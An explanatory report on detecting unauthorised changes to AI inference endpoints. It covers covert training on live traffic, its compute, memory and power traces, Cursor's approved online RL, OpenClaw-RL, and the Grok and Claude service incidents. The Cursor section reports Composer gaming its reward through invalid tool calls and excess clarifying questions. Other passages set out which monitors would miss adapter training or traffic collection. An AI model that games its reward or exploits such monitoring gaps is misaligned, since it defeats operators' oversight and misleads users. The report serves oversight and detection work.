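# Detecting unauthorised changes to AI inference endpoints, including training on live traffic

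## How an inference endpoint works and what training adds

An inference endpoint is a network address at which an AI model answers requests. The organisation that runs it, the operator, copies a finished model onto servers, approves that version for use and lets customers send it requests. Many chatbots and coding assistants work this way. The endpoint's live traffic consists of the requests users send and the answers they receive.

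Customers and operators both rely on the endpoint running the model that the operator approved, but an employee or an intruder can load a different model, alter the instructions that accompany every request, or train a model on live traffic without permission. Training on live traffic is probably the hardest of these to detect, because most of the work can happen away from the endpoint and the rest looks much like ordinary service. Following a single request shows how similar the two are.

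### One request, from prompt to answer

A language model works on tokens, fragments of text about the length of a short word. Its weights, or parameters, are the numbers set during training that determine what the model outputs. While the endpoint runs, the weights are in the memory of one or more GPUs, the processors that do nearly all the arithmetic.

When a request arrives, the server runs the whole prompt through the model at once, in a phase called prefill. For every token in the prompt, each layer of the model computes two lists of numbers, a key and a value, which the model uses when it processes later tokens. The server keeps them in GPU memory as the key-value cache (KV cache). Prefill ends with a probability for every possible next token, usually given as a logprob, the logarithm of that probability. The server draws the first token of the answer from this distribution.

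The model generates the rest of the answer one token at a time, in a phase called decode. In each pass, it processes only the newest token, reads the cached keys and values of all earlier tokens, and outputs a probability distribution for the next token. An answer of 500 tokens therefore takes about 500 passes. Without the cache, each pass would have to process the entire text again.

The size of the cache in bytes is 2 (a key and a value) × bytes per number × size of each attention head × number of key-value heads × number of layers × number of tokens. *All About Transformer Inference*, a chapter of the online guide *How To Scale Your Model*, calculates that LLaMA 2-13B, an older open model from Meta, needs 6.7 GB of cache for a single sequence of 8,192 tokens, compared with 26 GB for its weights. The memory a server needs for its users therefore rises and falls by gigabytes as conversations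 start and end.

Servers also process many requests together. *An Approximate Queueing Model of LLM Inference Serving for SLO-Driven Autoscaling* (2026) describes continuous batching as standard in modern systems. With this method, a request joins the running batch when it arrives and leaves when its answer is complete, without waiting for the others. Each time the server reads the weights, it produces a token for every request in the batch.

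The server reads the weights at every step of this process but doesn't change them, so later users get the same model as earlier ones. Two users who send the same prompt may still get different answers because the server draws tokens at random, but it draws them from the same distribution, apart from rounding differences.

### What a training step adds

A forward pass is one run of tokens through the model from the first layer to the last. Prefill is a forward pass, and so is each step of decode. A training step also begins with a forward pass, over text whose continuation the trainer already has. The training software compares the model's probabilities with the tokens that actually came next and computes the loss, a single number that measures the mismatch. A backward pass then goes through the layers in reverse order and computes a gradient for each weight, which is how the loss would change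 if that weight moved slightly. An optimiser, most often Adam, uses the gradients to adjust the weights. Further training of a trained model is called fine-tuning, and training on an endpoint's traffic would normally take this form.

The number of operations needed to process a token depends on the number of parameters, N. In a forward pass, each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition per token, for a total of about 2N operations. Training adds a backward pass, which needs two matrix products of the same size in every layer, one to pass the error back to the previous layer and one to compute the gradients of the layer's own weights. These add 4N operations, bringing the total to 6N. *TESSERA v2* (2026), a paper on Earth-observation models, derives the figure this way for a single layer. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, multiplies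 the forward-pass operations by three to estimate training compute. The rule leaves out the attention computation, which grows with the length of the text. For models that use only some of their weights on each token, N counts only the weights in use.

For a model with N parameters, a forward pass takes about 2N operations per token and a training step about 6N. With 8 billion parameters, that is about 16 billion and 48 billion operations. An endpoint that served every token and also trained on it once, with a separate forward pass for the training, would do 8N operations per token instead of 2N. This fourfold increase would be easy to notice. But an operator who trained on one request in a hundred would add only 3%, which is far less than traffic ordinarily varies from hour to hour.

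Memory changes more than arithmetic does. Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues (2019), in *ZeRO*, gave the count that engineers still use for training with Adam in mixed precision, where the forward and backward passes run on 16-bit numbers and the optimiser keeps 32-bit ones. It comes to 16 bytes per parameter:

| Item in GPU memory | Bytes per trainable parameter | Full fine-tuning, 8 billion parameters | Adapter with 40 million parameters |
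|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, 16-bit | 2 | 16 GB | 0.08 GB |
| Gradients, 16-bit | 2 | 16 GB | 0.08 GB |
| Optimiser's 32-bit copy of the weights | 4 | 32 GB | 0.16 GB |
| Running average of the gradients | 4 | 32 GB | 0.16 GB |
| Running estimate of their variance | 4 | 32 GB | 0.16 GB |
| Total | 16 | 128 GB | 0.64 GB |

Serving needs only the 16 GB in the first row, plus the KV cache. Sixteen bytes per parameter is a convention, and other set-ups use less memory. For example, How To Scale Your Model puts the weights and optimiser state of a 13-billion-parameter model at about 140 GB, while the convention, excluding gradients, would give 182 GB.

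The last column describes LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a fine-tuning method that freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added weights, called the adapter. *LoRA Without Regret*, a September 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, gives the modified weight matrix as W′ = W + γBA, where W is the frozen matrix, γ is a constant, and B and A are thin matrices whose shared inner dimension is the rank. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, which has nearly 17 million numbers, a rank-16 adapter has about 131,000. The article gives 0.70 billion adapter parameters for Llama-3.1-8B at rank 256 on all layers, which scales down to about 44 million at rank 16, so 40 million is a realistic size. LoRA also skips the gradients of the frozen weights, so it takes slightly more than two thirds as many operations as full fine-tuning, or about 4N.

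The adapter state adds 0.64 GB to the 16 GB of weights that the endpoint already holds. The increase is less than a tenth of the size of the cache that one long conversation used in the LLaMA 2-13B example. Monitoring total memory use would easily detect full fine-tuning but could well miss adapter training.

Both figures leave out activations, the intermediate results of the forward pass. Training must keep them until the backward pass has used them, while serving discards them almost at once. Activations can take more memory than everything else. Rajbhandari and colleagues put them at about 60 GB for a model of only 1.5 billion parameters, with 32 sequences of about a thousand tokens each. Recomputing most of them during the backward pass reduced that to about 8 GB but added a third more computation. A trainer can also save memory by using smaller batches. LoRA still needs activations,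 because training has to pass the error back through the frozen layers.

When several GPUs train a model together, each usually processes its own share of the data, and they average their gradients before updating the weights. By the standard formula in *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026), each of M GPUs sends and receives 2(M − 1)/M times the size of the gradients at every step. With eight GPUs, that is 28 GB per GPU per step for 16 GB of gradients, and 0.14 GB for the 40-million-parameter adapter. Requests and answers take a few bytes per token. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, propose to exploit this gap by giving a group of chips external links with enough bandwidth for inference tokens but too little for training gradients. Traffic inside such a group is a weaker sign of training, because GPUs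 running a model too large for one GPU also exchange data during ordinary inference.

Training software also saves checkpoints to disk. These are copies of the weights that a run can resume from or a server can load. A checkpoint of the 8-billion-parameter model takes at least 16 GB, and 96 GB more if it includes the optimiser's state. The adapter's weights alone take 80 MB, which would be easy to overlook on a busy storage system.

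### Why three times the operations is not three times the power

To produce one token for one user, a GPU has to fetch every weight from its memory, which means 16 GB for the 8-billion-parameter model. *The xPU-athalon* (2026) lists a memory bandwidth of 3.35 TB per second for the H100, a widely used NVIDIA GPU. At that rate each step takes at least 4.8 milliseconds, so one user can get at most about 210 tokens a second. The arithmetic takes a small fraction of that time. Each two-byte weight needs two operations, or one per byte, while the newer H200 can do about 206 operations for every byte it fetches, according to *The Illusion of Power Capping in LLM Decode* (2026).

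Decode is therefore memory-bound, meaning that memory bandwidth limits its speed and the arithmetic units are mostly idle. Prefill and training are compute-bound because each weight, once fetched, is used for hundreds or thousands of tokens. Batching narrows the difference, and with about 200 requests in a batch, the multiplications by the weights become compute-bound in decode too. Attention does not benefit in the same way because each request has its own cache to read, and *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that it stays memory-bound at any batch size.

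Chips still draw substantial power during decode, when many of their arithmetic units are idle. *The xPU-athalon* reports that, for Llama-3.1-8B, prefill drew 75–100% of a chip's rated power, while decode on NVIDIA's A100 and H100 drew roughly 50–60% and an idle GPU drew 20%. *Seeing is Free, Speaking is Not* (2026) found that average power stayed flat across different inputs on two small devices, a laptop GPU and an embedded module, and attributes this to memory traffic, which uses a large part of the power budget by itself. Energy use tracks the operation count even less closely. Each prompt or answer token takes about 2N operations, yet *A Systematic Characterization of LLM Inference on GPUs* (2025) found that decode dominated total energy and prefill's share was negligible.

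Training probably draws about as much power as prefill, since both are compute-bound. If so, a GPU that switched from decode to training would draw between 1.25 and 2 times as much power as before, while one that switched from prefill to training would draw hardly any more. Most of the extra operations in training would lengthen the time spent at high power. A service that reads long documents and writes short answers could therefore have an average power draw much like that of training.

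Changes in power draw over time are a better sign of training, at least for large runs. GPUs that train together compute at the same time and then exchange gradients at the same time, so their power draw rises and falls with each iteration. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) models training as this cycle. *EasyRider* (2026) reports that the power draw of large clusters may drop by 80–95% within a fraction of a second, every few seconds. In a serving cluster, requests arrive at different times, so their peaks tend to average out. A LoRA run on one GPU has no gradient exchange and so lacks this part of the pattern, but other signs remain. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) reports distinguishing training from other work using only a GPU's built-in counters.

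### Sign-off

Measurements of this kind can show that an endpoint is training or that its model has changed, but not that anyone did something wrong, because operators routinely update their models. A change to a service, or a new use of its data, is unauthorised if it lacks sign-off, which is recorded approval from whoever is entitled to give it.

That definition covers two kinds of approval, which come from different people. Approval to change the model comes from whoever is responsible for the service inside the operator's organisation, such as a release manager, and possibly also from a customer whose contract names a fixed version. Permission to use the data comes from the people or companies who sent the requests, through a contract, a setting or some basis in law. Having one does not mean having the other. An engineer who fine-tunes the live model on text that every user has agreed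 to share, but skips the release process, has permission to use the data but no approval for the change. A company that copies customers' conversations into the training set of a future product, against its own terms, lacks permission to use the data even though it has not changed the endpoint.

Approvals need to be recorded because a detector's alarm is only useful if someone can compare it with a list of approved changes. An outsider can't tell a change that a manager approved only in conversation from one that nobody approved.

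### Three routes from live traffic to training

Live traffic can be used for training in three ways, which differ in where the training happens and whether its result returns to the endpoint.

**Route 1: training on the serving GPUs.** This route uses capacity that would otherwise sit idle. *DeltaServe* (Chen, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) reports that average load on a coding service run by the software company Nutanix was roughly 60% of what the hardware could handle. The system uses spare capacity like this for LoRA fine-tuning. Before each batch starts, a scheduler estimates how long the waiting requests can be delayed and adds as many training samples as fit in that time. The forward pass for a training sample is the same computation as prefill, so the samples can run in the same batch as users' requests. Small additions to the serving software save the activations, and a separate process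 on the same GPU runs the backward pass and updates the adapter, giving way whenever requests need the capacity.

On the Nutanix trace, DeltaServe kept inference within its latency targets throughout. A customer who checks only that answers arrive on time would not notice the training, but one who timed every token might, because the scheduler uses any slack in the targets for training. The published version of DeltaServe trains on a prepared body of text, but live requests are already on the same machine, and passing them to the trainer would be a modest change. The endpoint's answers change only when the server starts using the trained adapter to respond to users.

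**Route 2 is to train elsewhere and load the new weights into the endpoint.** *When RL Meets Adaptive Speculative Training* (Wang, Bie and colleagues, 2026) presents Aurora, a system that does this for speculative decoding. In speculative decoding, a small draft model proposes several tokens ahead, and the main model checks them in one pass and keeps the longest run it accepts. Aurora streams the accepted and rejected tokens from live traffic into a buffer. A separate training server uses them to improve a copy of the draft model and periodically sends back new weights, which the endpoint loads without restarting.

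Aurora updates only the draft model. The main model stays fixed and still decides which tokens to accept, so the quality of the answers is preserved, and generation is 1.25 times as fast as with a well-trained draft model that never updates. A test of the answers should therefore find no change, even though weights at the endpoint change repeatedly on live traffic. A record of all the weights loaded would show every update. If an operator trained the main model in the same way, the answers would change too.

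In **Route 3**, the operator, or someone with access to its systems, copies requests and answers to storage and later trains a different model on them. Copying the text uses the network and disks. The endpoint still receives the same requests, runs the same forward passes on the same weights and draws its tokens from the same distribution as it would without the copying.

No test of the answers can therefore reveal route 3, however many questions the tester asks. A detector that works from answers alone will flag a collecting endpoint exactly as often as an innocent one, so its detection rate equals its false-alarm rate, the share of innocent cases it flags. Checking the weights or metering the power of the serving GPUs will not reveal it either. A small exception arises when the collector wants more than text. Aurora can also send the model's internal states to its buffer. For the 13-billion-parameter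 model above, one set of these states for 8,000 tokens takes about 80 MB, compared with some tens of kilobytes for the text. Sending the states would add visible traffic, though still no training.

The table sets out the traces that each route could leave.

| Where to look | Route 1: training on the serving GPUs | Route 2: training elsewhere, new weights loaded | Route 3: collecting traffic for another model |
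|---|---|---|---|
| GPU activity | Backward passes, stored activations and optimiser state; gradient exchange if several GPUs train together | No training on the serving GPUs; a short burst of loading at each update | Same as ordinary service |
| Weights | Adapter or full weights change in GPU memory, step by step | Change at each update | No change |
| Answers | Change once the endpoint uses the trained weights | Change after an update, unless only a draft model is new | No change |
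| Data flows | Requests pass to a training process, perhaps within one machine; checkpoints go to disk | Traffic flows out and weights flow in | Traffic flows out |
| Bills | Little or no new hardware; more electricity | Training GPUs, storage and data transfer | Storage and data transfer; the training cost falls on another project |

The outward flow in the last column is weak evidence by itself, because operators commonly keep logs for billing, debugging and detecting abuse. A log that someone later uses for training looks the same when it is created as one that nobody opens again. The distinction between routes 2 and 3 also depends on what happens afterwards. An endpoint on route 2 behaves exactly like one on route 3 until the first new weights arrive, and someone who first collected the data for another model can load the resulting weights into the original endpoint months later.

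## Cursor: training a coding model on live traffic with approval

Cursor is a code editor with built-in AI models, and the company behind it openly trains two of them on live traffic. Tab suggests the programmer's next edit. Composer is an agent, a model that carries out longer tasks by reading files, changing code and running commands. In posts from September 2025 and March 2026, Cursor's engineers explained how they turn users' reactions into training data and deploy the new weights to users. All the performance figures in the posts are the company's own.

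Both models are trained with reinforcement learning (RL), in which software gives each of the model's own outputs a score, called the reward, instead of comparing the output with existing text. The optimiser then adjusts the weights to make high-reward outputs more likely. Cursor bases the reward on what users do next.

### Tab: learning from accepted and rejected suggestions

Tab runs whenever a user types a character or moves the cursor, which adds up to more than 400 million requests a day (Jain, 2025, *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*). If the model is confident enough, the editor shows a suggestion, which the user can accept by pressing the Tab key.

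Jain explains the reward with a simplified example in which Cursor wants to show only suggestions with at least a 25% chance of acceptance. An accepted suggestion gets a reward of 0.75, a rejected one gets −0.25, and showing nothing gets 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), which simplifies to p − 0.25. This is positive only when p is above 25%. Cursor's actual reward also accounts for the suggestion's size and for jumps to other places in the code.

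To update the weights, the trainer estimates the gradient of the average reward:

∇J(θ) = E[∇ log π(a | s, θ) · R(s, a)]

Here s is the state of the user's code, a is the suggestion, R is its reward, and π(a | s, θ) is the probability that a model with weights θ makes that suggestion. The formula works only if the suggestions came from the model that the trainer is updating. After one update, the logged suggestions come from an older model, so Cursor has to deploy the new weights and collect new reactions before the next step. In September 2025 this took 1.5 to 2 hours, which would allow 12 to 16 rounds a day. About 25 to 33 million requests would arrive during each round, though Jain does not say how many the trainer used.

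The method therefore involves changing the weights often. Someone who secretly trained a model this way would have to load new weights just as often or accept a less reliable gradient.

Cursor reports that the resulting Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. If both are relative changes on the same traffic, the number of accepted suggestions barely changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and nearly all of the increase in acceptance rate came from dropping suggestions that users would have rejected.

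A company can also hold back suggestions without retraining its model. Jain describes a 2022 analysis of GitHub Copilot, a competing product, which found that Copilot used a small separate model to score each situation on 11 features and hid the suggestion if the score was below 15%. Such a filter changes what users see but not the main model's weights. An outsider who noticed fewer suggestions could not tell whether the company had retrained the model or added a filter.

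### Composer: a new checkpoint every five hours

The Composer loop is slower and includes a test. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle that begins when software in the editor records how users respond to the current checkpoint's work. Most responses arrive within an hour. Cursor collects billions of tokens from these interactions, converts the responses into rewards and updates all the model's weights, which suggests full fine-tuning rather than a LoRA adapter. It then runs its evaluation suites on the new checkpoint and deploys it if they show no significant regression.

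The cycle takes about five hours, so users of Auto, the setting in which Cursor chooses the model, could get a new version of Composer up to four times a day. As with Tab, the short cycle means the training data comes from a model close to the one being trained. Jackson and colleagues add that the reward signal is noisy even with such data, so training needs large batches.

One of the evaluation suites is CursorBench, Cursor's own benchmark. It is meant to simulate the terse requests and harder problems of real coding work, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. A later model, Composer 2.5, scored 63.2% on it, close to the 64.8% that Claude Opus 4.7 scored at its highest reasoning setting. A benchmark like this can detect a loss of coding skill, but a model could change in other ways and still pass.

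Cursor measured the benefit with A/B tests, in which different users get different versions. For Composer 1.5, the share of edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13% and latency fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues give no sample sizes or margins of error. Changes of 2–3% are too small for an individual user to notice.

The post also describes two faults in the reward. Composer often has to call tools, for example to read a file, and Cursor at first discarded examples in which the call was invalid. Invalid calls therefore never earned a negative reward, and Composer learned to make them on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as negative examples.

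The other fault was subtler. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so it could avoid a penalty by asking a clarifying question instead of making a risky edit. Questions are often useful, but nothing in the reward limited them, and the share of responses with edits would have kept falling. Jackson and colleagues credit monitoring, rather than the tests that each checkpoint had to pass, with catching this.

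Cursor argues that live training makes such faults easier to find than simulated training, because real users object when a model games its reward. This is plausible when those objections affect the reward. In both of these cases, the reward did not penalise the bad behaviour, and an engineer had to find the fault. An unapproved training loop would probably have no engineer assigned to look for such faults.

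### Where the training runs

Neither post identifies the machines that compute the updates, but other evidence suggests that they are separate from the ones that answer users. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company whose open model Kimi K2.5 is the basis of Composer 2, said that Cursor uses Kimi through a hosted RL and inference platform run by another company, Fireworks AI. The statement is quoted by Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about AI. In Composer's simulated training, new weights go back to an inference server after each update, according to AI Engineer, a conference organiser. *Keep the Tokens Flowing*, Hugging Face's survey of 16 open-source RL libraries, found that developers elsewhere had converged on running inference and training at the same time on separate groups of GPUs.

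Tab and Composer therefore almost certainly use route 2, which means training elsewhere and loading the new weights into the endpoint. The arrangement with Fireworks may have changed since 14 August, when Cursor (2026) announced that SpaceX had acquired it and would give it access to SpaceX's GPUs.

### Whose data Cursor may use

Cursor's permission to train on a customer's data depends on a setting called Privacy Mode. Under its *Data Use & Privacy Overview*, the company does not train on the data of customers who turn the setting on. If it is off, Cursor may store code, prompts and editor actions and use them to improve its features and train its models. This permission appears to cover route 3, collecting traffic for another model, as well as route 2, because it is not limited to the model the user was working with.

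With Privacy Mode off, Fireworks and two other inference providers may also temporarily store inputs and outputs to improve inference performance. This could include training a draft model, as Aurora does, but Cursor does not specify the method. Cursor may also share prompts and limited telemetry with the provider of a model the user selects, unless the account was created before 15 October 2025. Two users with the same setting can therefore have agreed to different data sharing.

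Model providers may keep conversations that trigger their abuse detectors even when Privacy Mode is on, so some data from excluded users can legitimately end up on disk.

Users choose the setting when they sign up. One user, who wrote a guide for the privacy company DeleteMe, allowed training by accident, so a recorded choice is not always deliberate. New products can also launch before the terms that would govern them are published. *Cursor Origin is on by default, and its data terms are missing* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Cursor switched on its code-hosting service for paid plans in August 2026 without publishing any data terms for it.

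### OpenClaw-RL: the loop as open-source software

Cursor built its training loop over years and across many parts of its product. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) offers a similar loop as open-source software for OpenClaw, a personal AI assistant. The user's device, a server that answers requests, a judge model that scores the answers, and a trainer all run at the same time without waiting for one another.

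The loop relies on users' next messages, which usually contain a reaction to the last answer. The judge reads each new message alongside the earlier answer and votes +1 for good, −1 for bad or 0 for unclear. It can vote several times and take the majority. A tool's output can also serve as the reaction, so the loop works even when no person replies. Requests that only organise the assistant's memory or do other background work produce no training data.

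If the reaction contains a correction, such as "you should have checked the file first", the judge also writes a short hint. The software adds the hint to the original prompt and calculates the logprobs the model would then have given various tokens. The difference between the logprobs with and without the hint determines which tokens training makes more or less likely. This feedback is far more detailed than a single score. Cursor used a similar technique for Composer 2.5, according to The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026).

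In the main experiment, the system used eight GPUs and a model with 4 billion parameters. Four GPUs trained the model, two answered requests and two did the judging. An update began after every 16 samples. Full fine-tuning of this model needs about 64 GB before activations, by the convention of 16 bytes per parameter. Each full set of new weights sent to the serving GPUs is 8 GB. Judging involves only forward passes, so it would look like more inference.

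The published algorithm computes the update, sends the weights to the server and empties the buffer. It does not test the new weights or wait for a person to approve them. According to Wang's page about *OpenClaw-RL*, training starts automatically in the background once enough usable data has arrived. This is reasonable for someone who runs the assistant on their own hardware, as the page suggests, because the same person owns the data and approves the changes. A company that put the same software behind a customer endpoint would need other people to approve both the use of the data and the changes to the model.

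Small batches also make the loop easy to manipulate. Each answer yields at most one sample, so a single user could supply all 16 samples in a batch through one long conversation. Wang and colleagues warn that misleading corrections or malicious instructions could poison the model, and that the trained weights may encode private information. The judge can also score answers wrongly even when nobody is trying to manipulate it. Its instructions treat every request for a change as negative feedback, so a user who changes their mind lowers the score of a good answer.

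The evidence that the method works comes from simulated users. A larger language model played a student, a teaching assistant and a teacher, each with a simple style preference, such as grading comments of at least 100 tokens. Wang and colleagues counted how many sessions passed before the assistant's first reply met the preference three times in a row. The average was 10.3 sessions when the three users shared a model and 15.0 when each had their own. With Mem0, a tool that stores notes from earlier conversations and adds them to the prompt, the averages were 14.5 and 15.1 respectively. When each user had a separate model, retraining was about as fast as keeping notes. Since keeping notes leaves the weights unchanged, an assistant's adaptation to its users is weak evidence of training.

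Other projects make the loop just as easy to start. AReaL, an open-source RL system, has an OpenClaw example that launches with one command on a machine with two GPUs, one for serving and one for training. The example model has only 0.6 billion parameters, and a commercial model would need much more hardware, but an operator would not have to write the loop from scratch. Both OpenClaw set-ups are on route 2, even when all the GPUs are in one machine. A monitor could catch the training if it covered the whole machine, but not if it watched only the serving GPUs.

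| | Cursor Tab | Cursor Composer | OpenClaw-RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the reward | User accepts or rejects a suggestion | User responses to the agent's work | Judge model's reading of the next message or tool result |
| Interval between updates | 1.5–2 hours | About 5 hours | 16 samples |
| Test before new weights go live | None described | Evaluation suites, including CursorBench | None in the published algorithm |
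| Route | 2, probably | 2, probably | 2 |

### The same loop without approval

If an engineer ran Cursor's training loop without permission, it would leave the same technical traces as an approved run. The model's answers would change by the same small amounts, and users might well prefer the new ones. Running continuously at the speeds Cursor reports, the loop would produce 360 to 480 Tab checkpoints and up to 144 Composer checkpoints in a 30-day month. A detector that flagged every change would therefore raise hundreds of alarms about approved updates.

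Only the operator's records could distinguish them. Those records must first show which consent setting applied to each interaction when it was collected, because users can change the setting later. If a faulty filter let in data from Privacy Mode users, the error would not be obvious from the weights. Its effect would also persist, because each checkpoint starts from the previous one. The only sure way to remove it would be to return to a checkpoint from before the fault and train again.

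A test result is useful evidence if it identifies the exact checkpoint that went live. It doesn't prove approval on its own, because an unauthorised trainer could run the same tests and pass.

Release approval is harder to define when there are several releases a day. Jackson and colleagues write that Cursor deploys a checkpoint if the results are good, but they don't say whether a person decides each time. At this pace, an operator would more likely approve the procedure once and let the software apply it. That approval would have to specify the permitted data, the reward and the tests, and a change to any of them would need new approval. Under this scheme, Cursor's repairs to the reward would have needed new approval, because they changed what every later checkpoint learned.

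On route 3, there is no new checkpoint at the endpoint to compare with a list of approvals, so investigators depend even more on records of where data went and who permitted it. Cursor has faced a question of this kind. The Information's *Cursor Staff Investigated Whether Confidential Data Reached SpaceX for AI Training* reports that Cursor engineers discovered a potential problem while the company was developing the assistant Grok Bot, in the weeks before SpaceX's AI unit launched it in August 2026.

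## Grok and Claude: service changes that were unauthorised or went unnoticed

Cursor approves and announces its updates, but in 2025 and 2026 xAI and Anthropic had to explain changes to live services that nobody had approved or whose effects their own checks had missed. None of these changes involved training, but they are useful evidence of how people notice that an endpoint has changed, because the companies later published the causes and, in most cases, the dates.

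### Grok's system prompt, February to July 2025

Grok is the chatbot of Elon Musk's AI company, xAI (now SpaceXAI). People can use it directly or through a bot that replies to posts on the social network X. Like most chatbots, it follows a system prompt, instructions that the operator's software adds to every conversation. Editing the prompt changes the answers for every user without changing the weights. A record of the weights would not show the edit, and the serving GPUs would do almost the same work as before.

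Because xAI let users read Grok's prompt, several X users were able to find a new line in it in February 2025. The line told Grok to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Igor Babuschkin, xAI's chief engineer, said that an employee had pushed the change without asking anyone for confirmation (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). He said xAI reverted the change immediately once people pointed it out, but he did not say how long it had been live.

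Babuschkin thought the system was working as it should, and he had a point about the open prompt, which is how users caught the change. But one employee had been able to alter a public service without a second person's approval, and in the remarks Nolan quotes, Babuschkin announced no new controls to prevent that from happening again.

The next unauthorised change came at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, when someone modified the prompt of the reply bot on X. Grok began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, including one about a baseball player's salary. Users shared screenshots of the replies. The behaviour stopped within a few hours, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*, but xAI took more than a day to explain it.

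In the explanation, which VentureBeat reprinted, xAI said that the modification had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and that whoever made it had bypassed the company's code review for prompt changes. xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, add checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, and set up a 24-hour team to respond to bad answers that automated systems missed.

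xAI did not name a culprit or explain how the change got past review. The phrase "rogue employee" comes from one of Grok's own replies, which is not evidence, since a model has no special knowledge of who edited its prompt. The promise about employees does imply that one was responsible. Grok also questioned the Holocaust death toll around this time, and The Decoder (2025) noted that xAI had not clarified whether the same edit was the cause.

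For hours on 8 July, Grok praised Hitler and endorsed antisemitic conspiracy theories. xAI blamed a faulty update. According to its statement, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, a change to code upstream of the reply bot added discarded instructions to the bot's prompt at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July. One instruction encouraged Grok to be blunt and not to worry about offending people, and another told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering.

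xAI's staff noticed the replies that morning and ran ablations to find the lines responsible, according to the part of the statement that Willison (2025) quotes. In an ablation, engineers remove parts of a system, here lines of the prompt, and compare the results. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot, so at least three hours passed between the first sighting and the shutdown. The company then deleted the instructions and promised more testing before releases.

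The July incident also shows that it is hard to tell from a model's answers what kind of change was made. Musk had announced on 4 July that xAI had "improved" Grok significantly, and members of Congress asked why a reasonable observer should not blame the training data and weights. Lily Lim, xAI's head of legal affairs, replied that the company had not altered the model's parameters, training data or fine-tuning, as Jewish Insider reported. That may well be true, but the lawmakers could not check it from Grok's posts.

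### Whether xAI's controls worked

xAI did publish its prompts, but the July incident exposed a gap within two months. One of the instructions that the company blamed did not appear anywhere in the published history, as Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, pointed out. xAI updated the public copy by hand, and he urged it to make the copy update automatically whenever a new prompt went live. Nobody could have found that instruction by reading the published prompts.

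The control seems to have lapsed since then. In September 2026, SpaceXAI's GitHub page listed the prompt repository as last updated on 18 November 2025, although the company had updated several other repositories in the previous few weeks. The company more likely stopped publishing changes to the prompts than left them unchanged for ten months.

There is less evidence about the other two promises. xAI has not shown that employees can no longer bypass review, and a rule about editing the prompt might not have covered the July update, which changed the prompt through other code. As for the 24-hour team, xAI (2025) wrote in its safety framework that it monitors public interactions with Grok and responds rapidly to signs of risk. The 16 hours in July are better evidence than this claim, and suggest that monitoring was slow even when the bad answers were public and extreme.

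### Anthropic's infrastructure bugs, August and September 2025

The changes to Claude, Anthropic's family of models, were much harder to see. Anthropic serves Claude through its own API, the interface other software uses to send requests, and through Amazon's and Google's cloud services. It runs the models on NVIDIA GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three overlapping bugs that made answers worse.

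The longest-lasting bug was a routing error. From 5 August, Anthropic's systems sent about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for an upcoming version that could handle a million tokens of text. On 29 August, a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests across servers, unintentionally sent more short requests to those servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

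The harm was uneven because follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first. Some users had a run of bad answers while others saw nothing unusual, so two customers of the same model could have reached opposite conclusions about whether it had changed. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message misrouted during this period. On Amazon's service, misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests, and on Google's it stayed below 0.0004%.

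The second bug began on 25 August with a misconfiguration of the TPU servers. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very rare, so a few users who wrote in English got Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of an answer. Others got obvious syntax errors in code. Anthropic rolled the change back on 2 September.

The third bug affected how the server chose each token. Claude's servers draw only from the most probable tokens, usually those whose probabilities add up to 0.99 or 0.999. On TPUs, the software has to sort probabilities spread over several chips. The model computed them as 16-bit numbers, but the compiler, which translates the code into instructions for the chip, converted some operations to 32 bits. Rounding differences between servers are normally harmless, but this mismatch sometimes made steps disagree about which token was most probable, and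 the server then dropped that token from consideration.

Anthropic had worked around one form of this problem in December 2024. In late August 2025, its engineers rewrote the sampling code and removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the cause. The workaround had been hiding a separate fault in approximate top-k, a fast method for finding the most probable tokens, which sometimes returned completely wrong results for certain batch sizes and model configurations. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Anthropic confirmed the bug in Claude Haiku 3.5 and rolled back the code for that model on 4 September. It also rolled back the code for Opus 3 on 12 September, after users reported problems consistent with the bug, and for Sonnet 4 as a precaution.

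### Why Anthropic's checks missed them

Users started to complain in early August, but Anthropic could not at first tell their reports apart from the usual variation in feedback. It opened an investigation late in the month. By then it had run its usual checks, which included benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance metrics and release to a small "canary" group before everyone else. The benchmarks did not reveal the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake.

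A benchmark could miss this misrouting. Suppose a model normally answers 80% of 1,000 questions correctly. If each answer is an independent draw, the score has a standard deviation of about 1.3 percentage points. Misrouting 0.8% of the questions would lower the score by at most 0.64 points, even if every misrouted answer were wrong. At the 16% peak, if the fault spoiled one in ten of the misrouted answers that would otherwise have been correct, the score would fall by about 1.3 points, which is still within the noise of a single run. A tester would need many more questions, or questions chosen because the fault affects them.

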